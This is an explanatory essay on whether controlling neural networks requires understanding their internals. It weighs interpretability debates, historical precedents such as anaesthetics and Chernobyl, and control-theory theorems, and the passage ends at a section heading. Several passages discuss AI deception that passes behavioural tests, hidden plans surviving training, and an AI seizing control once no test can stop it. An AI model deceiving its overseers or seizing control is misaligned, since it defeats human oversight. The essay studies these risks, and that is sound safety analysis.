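# Whether controlling a learning system requires understanding how it works, and whether its learned representations keep changing

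## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples or feedback. The people who build networks know this procedure in detail but usually know much less about how the finished network works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the inner workings of AI models "remain poorly understood".

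*Emergence and Control* (meanderingmoose, 2020), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this ignorance does stop people from controlling such systems. On this view, controlling an intelligent system takes more understanding than creating it, and that understanding is out of reach because the system's concepts are opaque and never stop changing. The post drew no comments, but it sets out in a few pages an argument that more often appears in fragments, and its steps are explicit enough to check one at a time.

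### How training works

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, and adds up the products. It then applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, while activations are computed anew for every input. For example, a photo of a cat and a photo of a lorry produce different activations with the same weights.

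Training a cat recogniser starts from random weights, so its first answers are guesses. The programmer supplies thousands of labelled photos and a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong the answers are. Because the whole network is one long differentiable formula, calculus gives a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then takes a small step against its slope:

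new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

The learning rate, η, is a small number that the programmer picks. If the slope is 0.2 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.02. This method is called gradient descent, and after many batches of photos the answers become good.

Nothing in the formula refers to cats. The programmer decides how many neurons each layer has and how they connect but, as meanderingmoose points out, never has to think about claws, fur or whiskers. Large language models, the networks behind products such as ChatGPT, start out the same way, but their task is to predict the next word of a text. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they repeat this task trillions of times and can have billions or even trillions of weights.

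In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, what it has learned is held in millions of weights, and although researchers can inspect every one, they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this is because what the network has learned cannot be compressed into a few rules. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules never to lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for the board game Go, or for what cats look like, and a network that handles such a task has to store a great deal of irregular detail about the world. They leave open the possibility that someone will find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, which would let people write a powerful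 network directly instead of training it.

Researchers at MIT reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could write out the weights of a very small network that plays the video game Breakout. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result in a three-day sprint. The written networks are sparse (only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the MIT example are nonzero), and two language models independently translated a Breakout network back into ordinary code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states compared. Astra did worse at recognizing handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat program. Its written networks got about 50% right, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. This evidence covers only small networks and one task without a neat program, but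 it suggests that weights are not inherently unreadable. They become opaque through training, which people use when they have no program to write down.

### Representation, feature, probe, steering

meanderingmoose's argument turns on how a network "represents" its concepts. A toy case supplies the vocabulary for that. Suppose one layer of an image network has just two neurons, and that blue objects produce activations near (4, 1) while red objects produce activations near (1, 4).

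That pattern of activations is the network's representation of colour, because it carries the information about colour. Blueness is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In this layer it lies along a direction, and adding (3, −3) to the red pattern gives the blue one. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. A good probe for this layer would subtract the second number from the first and output "blue" if the result is positive. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs. If (3, −3) is added to the (1, 4) that a red car produces, the later layers receive (4, 1), as they would for a blue car.

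A probe tests whether information can be read from a network, but not whether the network uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, such as a steering experiment, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and observes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes this requirement in its definition of mechanistic work. Its example is a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Such neurons are unusual, partly because networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition).

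Researchers use "feature" and "concept" loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings researchers give it, from single neurons to components of larger circuits. "Concept" has a wider meaning still. Barez and colleagues use it to mean a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts and need not match any category people have a word for.

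### The argument of 2020

The post begins with the example of whirlpools forming behind a rock in a river. Making a whirlpool takes almost no knowledge, because dropping a rock into a river is enough. Keeping it exactly 3 cm wide requires a mathematical model of the flow, because the width depends on the size and shape of the rock and on the speed and depth of the water, all of which interact. Barriers in the water would affect the width, but not precisely. The computer designer Danny Hillis (1988) had already discussed whirlpools alongside thinking machines, and called it "a seductive idea" that enough artificial neurons, once connected, might simply begin to think.

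Transferred to intelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. Creating a system takes only the right starting conditions. For a network these are the layout of the neurons and a rule for updating their connections.
2. Controlling the system takes knowledge of how its behaviour arises from those conditions.
3. Partial control is as hard as total control, because all parts of the behaviour hang together. Someone who wants to fix a single part still has to model the whole.
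4. Nobody knows how a network encodes its concepts, so nobody can build in an instruction such as "do no harm to humans".
5. The concepts change constantly, as they must in any system capable of learning.

meanderingmoose concludes from these premises that direct constraints on an intelligent system are impossible, "or at least, computationally infeasible", leaving only indirect control through rewards and punishments, modeled on human law. Later defenders keep the first premise but change the analogy. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares gradient descent with natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding.

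The argument needs premise 3, on partial control, because if people could learn just enough about one behaviour to change it, their ignorance of everything else would hardly matter. The post supports this premise only with the whirlpool analogy, which can't show whether networks are as tightly interconnected as swirling water. Premise 4 describes a lack of understanding that research might fix. Premise 5 is meant to show that research can't fix it, because a map of a network's concepts would be out of date before anyone could use it.

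The post's definition of emergence is in tension with that permanence. meanderingmoose writes that a property is emergent when an observer could not predict it from the attributes of the parts, which depends on the observer. An experienced kayaker, for example, expects the whirlpool in a river. So "emergent" describes what somebody knows at a given time, and people can learn more. meanderingmoose also imagines a scientist who tracks every molecule in the river, for whom very little is emergent but very little is predictable either. Someone who has all of a network's weights is in roughly that position.

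The post also gives a concrete test case, in which a programmer wants a trained cat recogniser to skip one kind of cat. According to meanderingmoose, the programmer can do this from outside, by labelling all pictures of that kind "not a cat" during training, but can't do it by changing the network's internals, because it is unclear how the network represents that kind of cat. An experiment would refute the second claim by changing known internal parts of a recogniser so that it rejects Siamese cats, for example, but still accepts other cats.

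In the test case, the programmer can get the result, so the dispute is about how. The recogniser stops learning once its training has finished, and its concepts stop changing. The test case therefore relies on premises 2 to 4 and doesn't illustrate the premise about constant change.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

Seventy years earlier, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had accepted this ignorance but drawn a milder conclusion. He proposed building a thinking machine by programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He wrote that the machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer struggles to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

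He also reasoned that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment gets no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He therefore wanted a second channel, through which the teacher could give orders in a language. Developers of language models now use both of these forms of indirect control.

On changing concepts, Turing raised a puzzle close to premise 5. How can a machine's rules change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do? He answered that the rules that govern learning stay fixed, while the rules that learning alters have "only an ephemeral validity". In a modern network, gradient descent stays fixed and the weights change. So something in a learning system must change, but this does not mean that everything does or that the changes never settle.

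Turing's paper also describes the reverse of the teacher's case. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn from its replies how to predict the next one. Turing knew the mechanism completely because he had written it, but an outsider could not predict the program's replies, however many they had seen.

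### Three kinds of understanding, two kinds of control

This report therefore separates three kinds of understanding. Recipe understanding is knowing the architecture, data and training procedure used to produce a system. Behavioural understanding is being able to predict what the system does from observing its inputs and outputs, for instance knowing that the cat recogniser fails on hairless cats in poor light. Mechanistic understanding is knowing which internal computations produce a behaviour, well enough to predict the effect of changing them. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) similarly distinguishes a network's behaviour, the factors that generated it and its weights. Trott explains in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that researchers can know every weight and every mathematical operation and still not know which behaviour a given component serves, so having the weights is not enough for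 mechanistic understanding. How much knowledge is enough is partly a matter of convention, because the field shares no formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes.

Control can be direct or indirect. Direct control changes behaviour by acting on known internal parts, as when someone steers a system along an internal direction they have identified. Indirect control works through rewards, examples, instructions or outside constraints. Training counts as indirect even though it alters every weight, because the trainer chooses the examples without knowing what any particular weight does.

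With these distinctions the claim that control requires understanding breaks up into several claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

| Kind of control | What the claim then amounts to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect, in conditions like those already tested | People need mechanistic understanding | False: relabelling the cats takes the recipe, and checking the result takes behavioural understanding |
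| Indirect, in conditions nobody has tested | People need mechanistic understanding | Open |
| Direct | People need some mechanistic understanding | True by definition |
| Direct, of a single behaviour | People need a complete account of the network | Open |
| Direct, of a system that goes on learning | Nobody can get that understanding and keep it current | Open |

Most worries about AI safety fall in the second row. Barez and colleagues hold that mechanistic methods matter most for finding intentions that don't show in a system's outputs, for verifying that a capability is absent, and for guarantees that must cover untested inputs. They also warn, as the 2020 argument does not, that correctly identifying a mechanism does not automatically give researchers reliable control of the behaviour. Understanding may be necessary for some kinds of control but sufficient for very few.

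### What kind of evidence bears on each premise

Premise 1, that creation needs only starting conditions, hardly needs testing, since developers rely on it whenever they train a network. Evidence on premise 2 includes technologies and institutions that people managed before they could explain them, and theorems in control theory about what a controller must know about the system it controls. Experiments can test it more directly by comparing methods that use knowledge of a network's internals with methods that do not. These experiments also provide evidence about partial control if they change one behaviour and measure what else changes.

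Researchers can investigate whether people can find out how a network encodes its concepts by studying its internals in the laboratory. Testing the conclusion that only indirect control is feasible requires looking at the record of deployed systems and how their developers actually control them.

A network that keeps changing has to be measured repeatedly, and the results are easy to misread. Suppose the two neurons of the toy layer swapped roles, so that blue objects now gave (1, 4). The old probe would get every colour wrong, although the network still separated blue from red as well as before. This is re-encoding, and a new probe would read the colours correctly. If the network instead stopped distinguishing blue from green, the content would have changed, and retraining the probe could not recover the distinction. Measurements also have to separate changes in the weights, which come from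 further training, from changes in the activations, which can shift from one sentence of a conversation to the next while the weights stay fixed.

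## Arguments from aircraft, medicine, law and other precedents

Premise 2 of the 2020 argument, that controlling a system takes knowledge of how its behaviour arises, is a general claim about technology, so people who argue over it cite other technologies, as well as companies, children and criminals. Almost nobody in the debate thinks that researchers already understand large networks, and the disagreement is over how much this lack of understanding matters. One exception was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. One of the firm's partners later acknowledged that this was untrue, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

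### Why control might need understanding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in the program meant and could predict with some confidence what would happen if they changed it. Biochemists who suspect that a protein plays a part in Parkinson's disease know far less about that protein, and in the supplement Yudkowsky and Soares rank researchers of neural networks behind the biochemists. They guess that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, has come between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way needed to tackle the big problems in AI.

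Deep Blue is a good example of a system that its engineers completely understood, but it is weak evidence that control requires such understanding, because a chess program can only choose legal moves. Even with that understanding, the engineers couldn't predict its moves. If they had been able to, they could have beaten Kasparov without the computer.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more practical reason in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He calls the present ignorance of how AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He worries most about deception, which behavioural tests are least reliable at detecting because a deceptive system would behave well when tested. He compares such tests to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. He would like something closer to an MRI scan, so that developers could examine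 a model, correct the problem by training and then scan again.

Amodei bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He feared that this might be too late, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The goal is to detect problems, while training still plays the role of the drug in the medical comparison. Most of the control in Amodei's plan is therefore indirect, and developers need understanding mainly to check whether the control has worked.

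Nobody who argues that control requires understanding thinks understanding would be enough. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* warns that reading an AI's thoughts doesn't automatically let anyone change them.

### Why it might not

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, agrees that understanding is insufficient but denies that it is necessary. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) argues that people already align corporations and software without fully understanding them, by making them meet specifications, regulations and contracts. He suspects that the concepts inside a network are messy, so any description simple enough to read will sometimes be wrong. For safety, he would rather have a method that works in 99.999% of cases than one a person can follow. He still sees a use for interpretability in diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods produces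 more deception.

Barak's examples are much less opaque than a neural network, though. A company consists of people who can read a regulation and explain to a court what they did. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, notes that when the Linux kernel does something odd, the people who work on its code can often explain why within minutes. Aircraft designers may need longer, but not the decades that Byrnes thinks it might take to explain why a language model wrote "apple" instead of "banana". So even if no one understands a whole program, someone can usually work out any given part. This supports Barak's claim about *complete* understanding but is little evidence about systems whose parts nobody understands. Barak also admits that nobody yet knows how to make an AI comply reliably with a specification.

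Barak's precedent for reliability is commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per kilometre travelled took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. He doesn't expect AI developers to have that long, and they have no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules and that psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they doubt that anyone could compress what a large network has learned. They consider reducing terabytes of weights to about a paragraph, and add that this would lose the edge cases, where the dangers often are. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons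 and circuits.

The weather is an awkward example for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because forecasters can predict it but can't control it. Their alternative, representation engineering, identifies patterns linked to a trait such as honesty and then amplifies or suppresses them. This controls the network directly, and it requires some knowledge of the network's internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore disagree with Amodei more about the level at which to understand a network than about whether to look inside it. Their point about terabytes counts against a complete account of a model, but much less against trying to change one behaviour, which requires knowing only the relevant part.

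Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think the opacity of neural networks is exaggerated. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, observes that parents raise mostly decent children without being able to see or adjust their children's neurons. AI developers can read every weight and adjust them all by gradient descent, so she calls networks "white boxes". Belrose argues that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely, because it favours the simplest solution that performs well and a murder plot wouldn't improve the AI's feedback. Belrose and Pope made a similar case in their essay "AI is easy to control".

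Byrnes accepts that people have access to a network's internals but says this isn't the same as understanding them, and he would like both sides to stop using the terms "black box" and "white box". People can adjust many things they don't understand, as when a guitarist tunes a string by ear without knowing any physics. They also often understand things they can't change, such as eclipses.

Belrose claims that adjustment is enough, so her argument doesn't depend on adjustment being the same as understanding. But gradient descent calculates its slopes from the loss on the training examples. If a plan doesn't affect the network's outputs on those examples, removing it wouldn't change the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards removing it. Belrose relies on the preference for simple solutions to remove such plans, and how far it does so is an empirical question. Byrnes notes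 that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it.

He also limits the argument to systems that stop learning before people use them. Belrose and Pope count on experiments that developers can reset and repeat, but a system that learned from everything it did would be slightly different after each experiment.

### The first critical try

Belrose's optimism depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so developers have to see it fail, correct it and try again. Belrose quotes and disagrees with Yudkowsky, who thinks the deadly cases are those in which people must "get things right on the first sufficiently-critical try". Soares compares building a safe AI with building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch.

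Developers can test an AI only in situations where they could survive its failure. A sufficiently powerful AI will eventually face a situation in which it could seize control, and no test reproduces that situation, because a test is safe only if the AI can't succeed. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of how the AI would behave then. A theory of how the AI thinks might fill the gap, but the theory wouldn't get a real test until the AI was first put to real use. Newtonian mechanics predicted the motions of the planets extremely well for two centuries, but it would give the wrong course for a probe travelling near the speed of light. So the argument implies that understanding is necessary, but it also gives reason to doubt that our understanding will be good enough.

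Belrose replies that there is only a single try if AI improves in a sudden jump, but if each system is only modestly more capable than the last, developers can use the older, well-tested systems to help align the new one. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counters that every move to a new set of dangerous options is a separate try, although success at one provides evidence, and perhaps capable assistance, for the next. He calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and lists five things that make it worse, including opacity and the possibility that the AI is actively working against its developers.

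Carlsmith doesn't consider the problem hopeless in itself. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt, and he is confident that his best friend, Bob, wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. The moon landing fits the view that succeeding on a first try requires mechanistic understanding, because NASA had physical laws that predict a spacecraft's path well outside the conditions of any test. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10 had also taken a lunar module to within about 15 km of the surface. Carlsmith's trust in Bob fits the opposite view, because it comes from Bob's behaviour and a lifetime's experience of people rather than from neuroscience.

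### Five cases from history

The useful comparisons are the ones where it is possible to say what people understood and what their mistakes cost.

| Case | What people understood | What they controlled | Failures they could afford | Could the controlled thing respond strategically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetics, from the 1840s | The effects of a dose | Pain and consciousness | Many, though each could kill a patient | No |
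| Watt's governor, from 1788 | Every part, but not the stability of the whole | The speed of an engine | Many, and most were cheap | No |
| The Wright brothers' gliders, 1900–1902 | How wings of different shapes performed | Lift and steering | Many, on low, slow flights | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The danger from the rods, but only outside the control room | The power of a reactor | None on this scale | No |
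| Law | How people tend to behave | Conduct | Many, if each stays limited | Yes |

**Anaesthetics** are a counterexample to Amodei's claim that ignorance of this kind is nearly unprecedented. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846, and within months surgeons were using it on both sides of the Atlantic, although nobody knew how it worked. The London physician John Snow studied how much vapour patients were breathing and described the stages they passed through, so that others could judge the depth of anaesthesia from visible signs. This behavioural understanding was good enough to make surgery painless.

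In 1848 Hannah Greener, aged 15, died under chloroform during an operation on a toenail, and unexplained deaths continued for decades. In 1911 the physician Goodman Levy showed in cats that light doses of chloroform could set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. Doctors who gave very little because they believed only an overdose was dangerous had been exposing patients to this second risk. Using chloroform more safely therefore required an explanation of how it caused this kind of death, but not of how it removes consciousness, which is still not fully understood.

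Unlike an anaesthetic, **Watt's governor** worked in a way anyone could see. James Watt fitted his steam engines with a pair of spinning balls. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, which slowed the engine. Mills relied on such devices for decades, but some governors overcorrected, making the engine repeatedly speed up and slow down. Engineers dealt with this by trial and error. Friction helped to damp the swings, so a more finely made governor, which had less friction, could work worse.

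In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote down equations for the motion of the engine and governor together. He showed that the masses, friction and other quantities determined whether a small disturbance died away or grew. Engineers had been able to inspect every part for 80 years without knowing this. Byrnes's point about networks therefore also applies to a simple machine. The governor supports Belrose too, since the mills ran well before Maxwell's work.

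The Wright brothers learned to steer before they added an engine, and discussions of AI safety sometimes cite them for this, but most of their advantage came from measurement. Their early gliders flew worse than the aerodynamic data of the time predicted, so in the winter of 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wings and wing sections. Their 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings and a movable rudder, which kept the nose from swinging the wrong way in a turn. By the end of that year they had made over a thousand glides.

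The Wrights managed this without a mathematical theory of why wings produce lift. They understood how the separate parts behaved well enough to predict how a whole aircraft would fly. A similar approach to neural networks would need parts that behave the same way in isolation as inside the network, and it isn't obvious that networks have such parts. The same measurements gave the Wrights both more lift and better control, which fits Belrose's remark that alignment and capabilities work are "almost inseparable".

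At **Chernobyl**, the operators' means of stopping the reactor could speed it up, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency. Control rods absorb neutrons, so lowering them into a reactor normally slows the chain reaction. At Chernobyl, most rods also had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 m of water remained beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when a rod started down, its graphite displaced the water and sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. Lowering the rods all the way took 18 seconds.

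Engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania with reactors of the same type. According to the IAEA, the chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, but never did. Nobody added his recommended precautions to the operating instructions, apparently because people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise. On 26 April 1986 the crew created almost exactly those conditions during a low-power test, and the emergency shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor" in the explosion. Two workers died that night and another 28 died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

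The crew also misunderstood why their rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. They thought this was to keep the power evenly spread, and didn't know that with fewer rods, extra steam would raise the power more strongly, which would produce yet more steam. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes each time.

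Chernobyl supports premise 2 less strongly than it seems to, because people elsewhere in the industry already knew about the rods. The failure was in communication and repair. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, doubted that telling the operators would have been the right remedy. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International about another of the reactor's hazards, he argued that a reactor should be forbidden if it can explode in conditions its staff can't avoid. A precedent can also be unreliable while its history is unsettled. In 1986 the same advisory group had said that a Soviet account mainly blaming the operators was plausible, and it took six years to publish a correction.

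**Law** is meanderingmoose's model for controlling AI. It is the only one of the five cases in which those being controlled can work out what their controllers want and try to get around it. Courts have never needed to know how a defendant's brain works. Carlsmith likewise says that behavioural evidence is the main tool for understanding and controlling people, and that knowledge of the brain's mechanisms adds little.

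However, much of law's success may be due to the people it governs. Byrnes thinks that children grow into sociable adults mostly because evolution gave them the drives to do so, and that crediting their parents for this is almost as absurd as crediting them for the child's four-chambered heart. If he is right, lawmakers start with a population that mostly wants to get along, but AI developers can't assume that their systems will have similar drives.

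Legal control also tolerates failure. Barak quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson as saying that houses are safe from burglars because of their alarms, not their locks. An alarm works when the police are stronger than the burglar and the damage is limited, so it is little use against someone who can disable the police.

AI developers have one large advantage over legislators. As Carlsmith points out, they can in principle test a model in a huge range of safe situations at computer speed and isolate what triggers a bad response. Psychologists can't do this with people. Behavioural understanding of AI could therefore become much better than behavioural understanding of humans has ever been, although the tests would still have to be safe.

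### What an analogy can settle

Doctors controlled anaesthesia for more than a century without knowing how anaesthetics worked. This one counterexample is enough to refute premise 2 as a statement about control in general.

No number of such cases would show that people can control advanced AI in the same way. Law deals with subjects who respond strategically, but its failures are tolerable. A single failure at Chernobyl was intolerable, but the reactor had no aims and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. None of the five cases combines an unexplained mechanism, strategic behaviour and intolerable failures. Belrose expects AI to improve gradually enough for developers to correct their mistakes, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one mistake to be final. Further historical examples won't resolve this disagreement about how AI will develop.

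History is more helpful on how much understanding control requires. Doctors using chloroform, engineers using governors and the crew at Chernobyl could all control their systems under ordinary conditions, but they did not know the conditions in which the same actions would do harm. Knowing those conditions requires far less than a complete account of the system, and engineers at Ignalina found the danger three years before the Chernobyl accident. Premise 2 is most plausible as the narrower claim that controllers must know enough to tell when their methods will stop working. For some feedback systems, mathematicians have stated such requirements exactly.

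## What control theory says a controller must know

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a quantity where people want it despite outside influences, called disturbances. The device that counteracts disturbances is called a controller, or regulator. Several theorems in this field prove less than the claim they are known for, that control requires a model of the thing controlled. If proved, that claim would strongly support premise 2.

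### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety in the 1950s. It is a counting argument. Suppose that 12 different disturbances can hit a system, that the regulator has 3 possible responses, and that giving the same response to two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. At least one response then has to serve for four or more disturbances, so there will be at least four different outcomes. A regulator that is to produce the same outcome every time needs 12 responses. The general form appears in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page of the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica:

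V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety, the number of possibilities on a logarithmic scale. E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances and R for the responses. K is the variety absorbed by passive buffering, such as a house's insulation.

The law sets a minimum number of responses but doesn't require the regulator to understand the system. A regulator that chose at random among 12 responses would meet the minimum without regulating anything. The minimum also falls as more outcomes become acceptable. If any of four outcomes is acceptable, the minimum is 3 responses instead of 12. This counts against the premise that partial control is as hard as total control.

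The law applies only when no single response produces the same outcome for every disturbance. It therefore doesn't cover cutting a machine's power, which has the same outcome whatever the disturbance, as long as the switch works.

### The good regulator theorem

The most quoted result comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

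In their set-up, the system is in some state s, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator produces a response r, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend on s. The state and the response together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as outcomes become more varied. The theorem is that the simplest regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible has exactly one response to each state.

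The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. So an optimal regulator never mixes responses that have different outcomes. It may still mix responses that have the same outcome, but removing this randomness doesn't affect the outcome and leaves one response per state.

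That mapping is all that "model" means in the theorem. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the result "correct but trivial". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects that a regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model of a system of any complexity. So would a regulator that always did the same thing, if that happened to be optimal. The proof also assumes that the regulator receives the exact state of the system, so it never has to infer anything from partial evidence.

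The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is too strong, because they concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". Their criterion for good regulation, low entropy in the outcomes, also isn't what most people mean by regulation. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that low entropy makes outcomes vary less but doesn't make them the right outcomes. A thermostat that held a bedroom at a steady 60 °C would meet the criterion.

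The generalization covers regulators that observe only part of the system. They behave as if they first worked out the probability of each state from their observations and then chose a response. This result describes their behaviour and does not establish what is inside them.

Even if the slogan were true as it stands, it would be about the regulator, not whoever built it. Conant and Ashby allow that a model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", without anyone setting out to make one. A network trained to run a power station could contain an excellent model of the station that no human could read. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to premise 2, which is a claim about what people must understand.

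### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth also asked what would force a regulator to store a model in a stronger sense. In his version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator keeps a summary of the first round, and the second round determines which decision it must make. For example, a forecaster might have to throw away the morning's readings and keep only a note, without knowing whether the afternoon's question will be about rain, wind or frost.

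Wentworth proves that the note has to be equivalent to a full probability distribution over the states of the system, given the first round of data, if

- the decisions are optimal on average,
- the regulator must carry information from an earlier round to a later one,
- storage is costly, so the note is as short as it can be,
- and the possible questions are so varied that any two different distributions call for different answers to at least one of them.

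Two sets of readings need different notes when they imply different distributions, because some question then has a different best answer for each set. Otherwise, different notes would waste space.

This qualifies as an internal model, but the theorem's conditions are hard to meet. Language models do face open-ended questions, but no trained network is perfectly optimal or stores only the minimum information needed. The proof also allows any encoding that preserves the distribution. Where the theorem applies, researchers can expect to find the information somewhere in the system, but they can't use the theorem to locate it.

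In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues drop the requirement that a regulator be optimal. They treat an agent and its environment as a pair that moves deterministically from one joint state to the next in discrete steps. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

An observer can then list the environment states that occur with each internal state of the agent in that set, and treat each list as the agent's "belief" about its environment when it is in that internal state. Because the pair of states never leaves the set, what the agent senses never contradicts the belief, and the belief changes as a careful reasoner's would (allowing for some forgetting). Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

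Every good regulator therefore has a model, but the model may be worthless. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one state, so an observer attributes to it one belief that never changes, roughly that the door is somewhere it ought to be. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one is at the other extreme, because her beliefs change with the evidence. The theorem covers both cases, so they reject Conant and Ashby's advice to start designing a regulator by building a model.

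### A heater nobody understands

How little a designer can get away with is easiest to see in an example. Let x(t) be the temperature of a room at step t, u(t) the setting of a heating and cooling unit, and d a constant influence from outside:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·u(t) + d

The number b is the strength of the unit's effect on the room. The designer knows neither b nor d and installs this controller:

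u(t+1) = u(t) + k·(r − x(t))

Here r is the target temperature and k sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. The setting u stops changing only when x equals r, so if the room's temperature settles, it settles exactly at the target, whatever d is.

Whether it settles depends on b and k. Deviations from the resting point grow or shrink by a factor λ at each step, where λ solves

λ² − 1.5λ + 0.5 + bk = 0

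They die out if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size, which works out to 0 < bk < 0.5.

In this example, the target is 20 °C, d = 4, k = 0.2, and the room starts at 8 °C with the unit off. If b = 1, then bk = 0.2. The temperature climbs past the target to 23.6 °C at step 7, and from step 17 on it stays within half a degree of 20 °C. If b = 3, then bk = 0.6, and the same controller sends the temperature up to 34.8 °C, down to 1.7 °C, up to 42.4 °C and down to −7.5 °C, in swings that keep growing. Some of Watt's governors had the same fault. If b is negative because someone has wired the unit backwards, the controller makes a cold room colder.

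With k = 0.2, the controller works for any b between 0 and 2.5. The designer has to know the sign of b and an upper limit on its size, but not whether the unit burns gas or pumps heat. Someone who didn't know the sign could try k = 0.2 and switch to −0.2 if the temperature kept moving further from its target, provided the first attempt didn't harm the room or its occupants.

The designer also needs to know that the room settles by itself when nobody touches the unit, as the 0.5 implies. If that number were 1.1, any deviation would grow on its own, and no value of k would make this controller work. So the designer needs a few coarse facts about how the room responds, and being wrong about any of them can be disastrous.

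### The internal model principle

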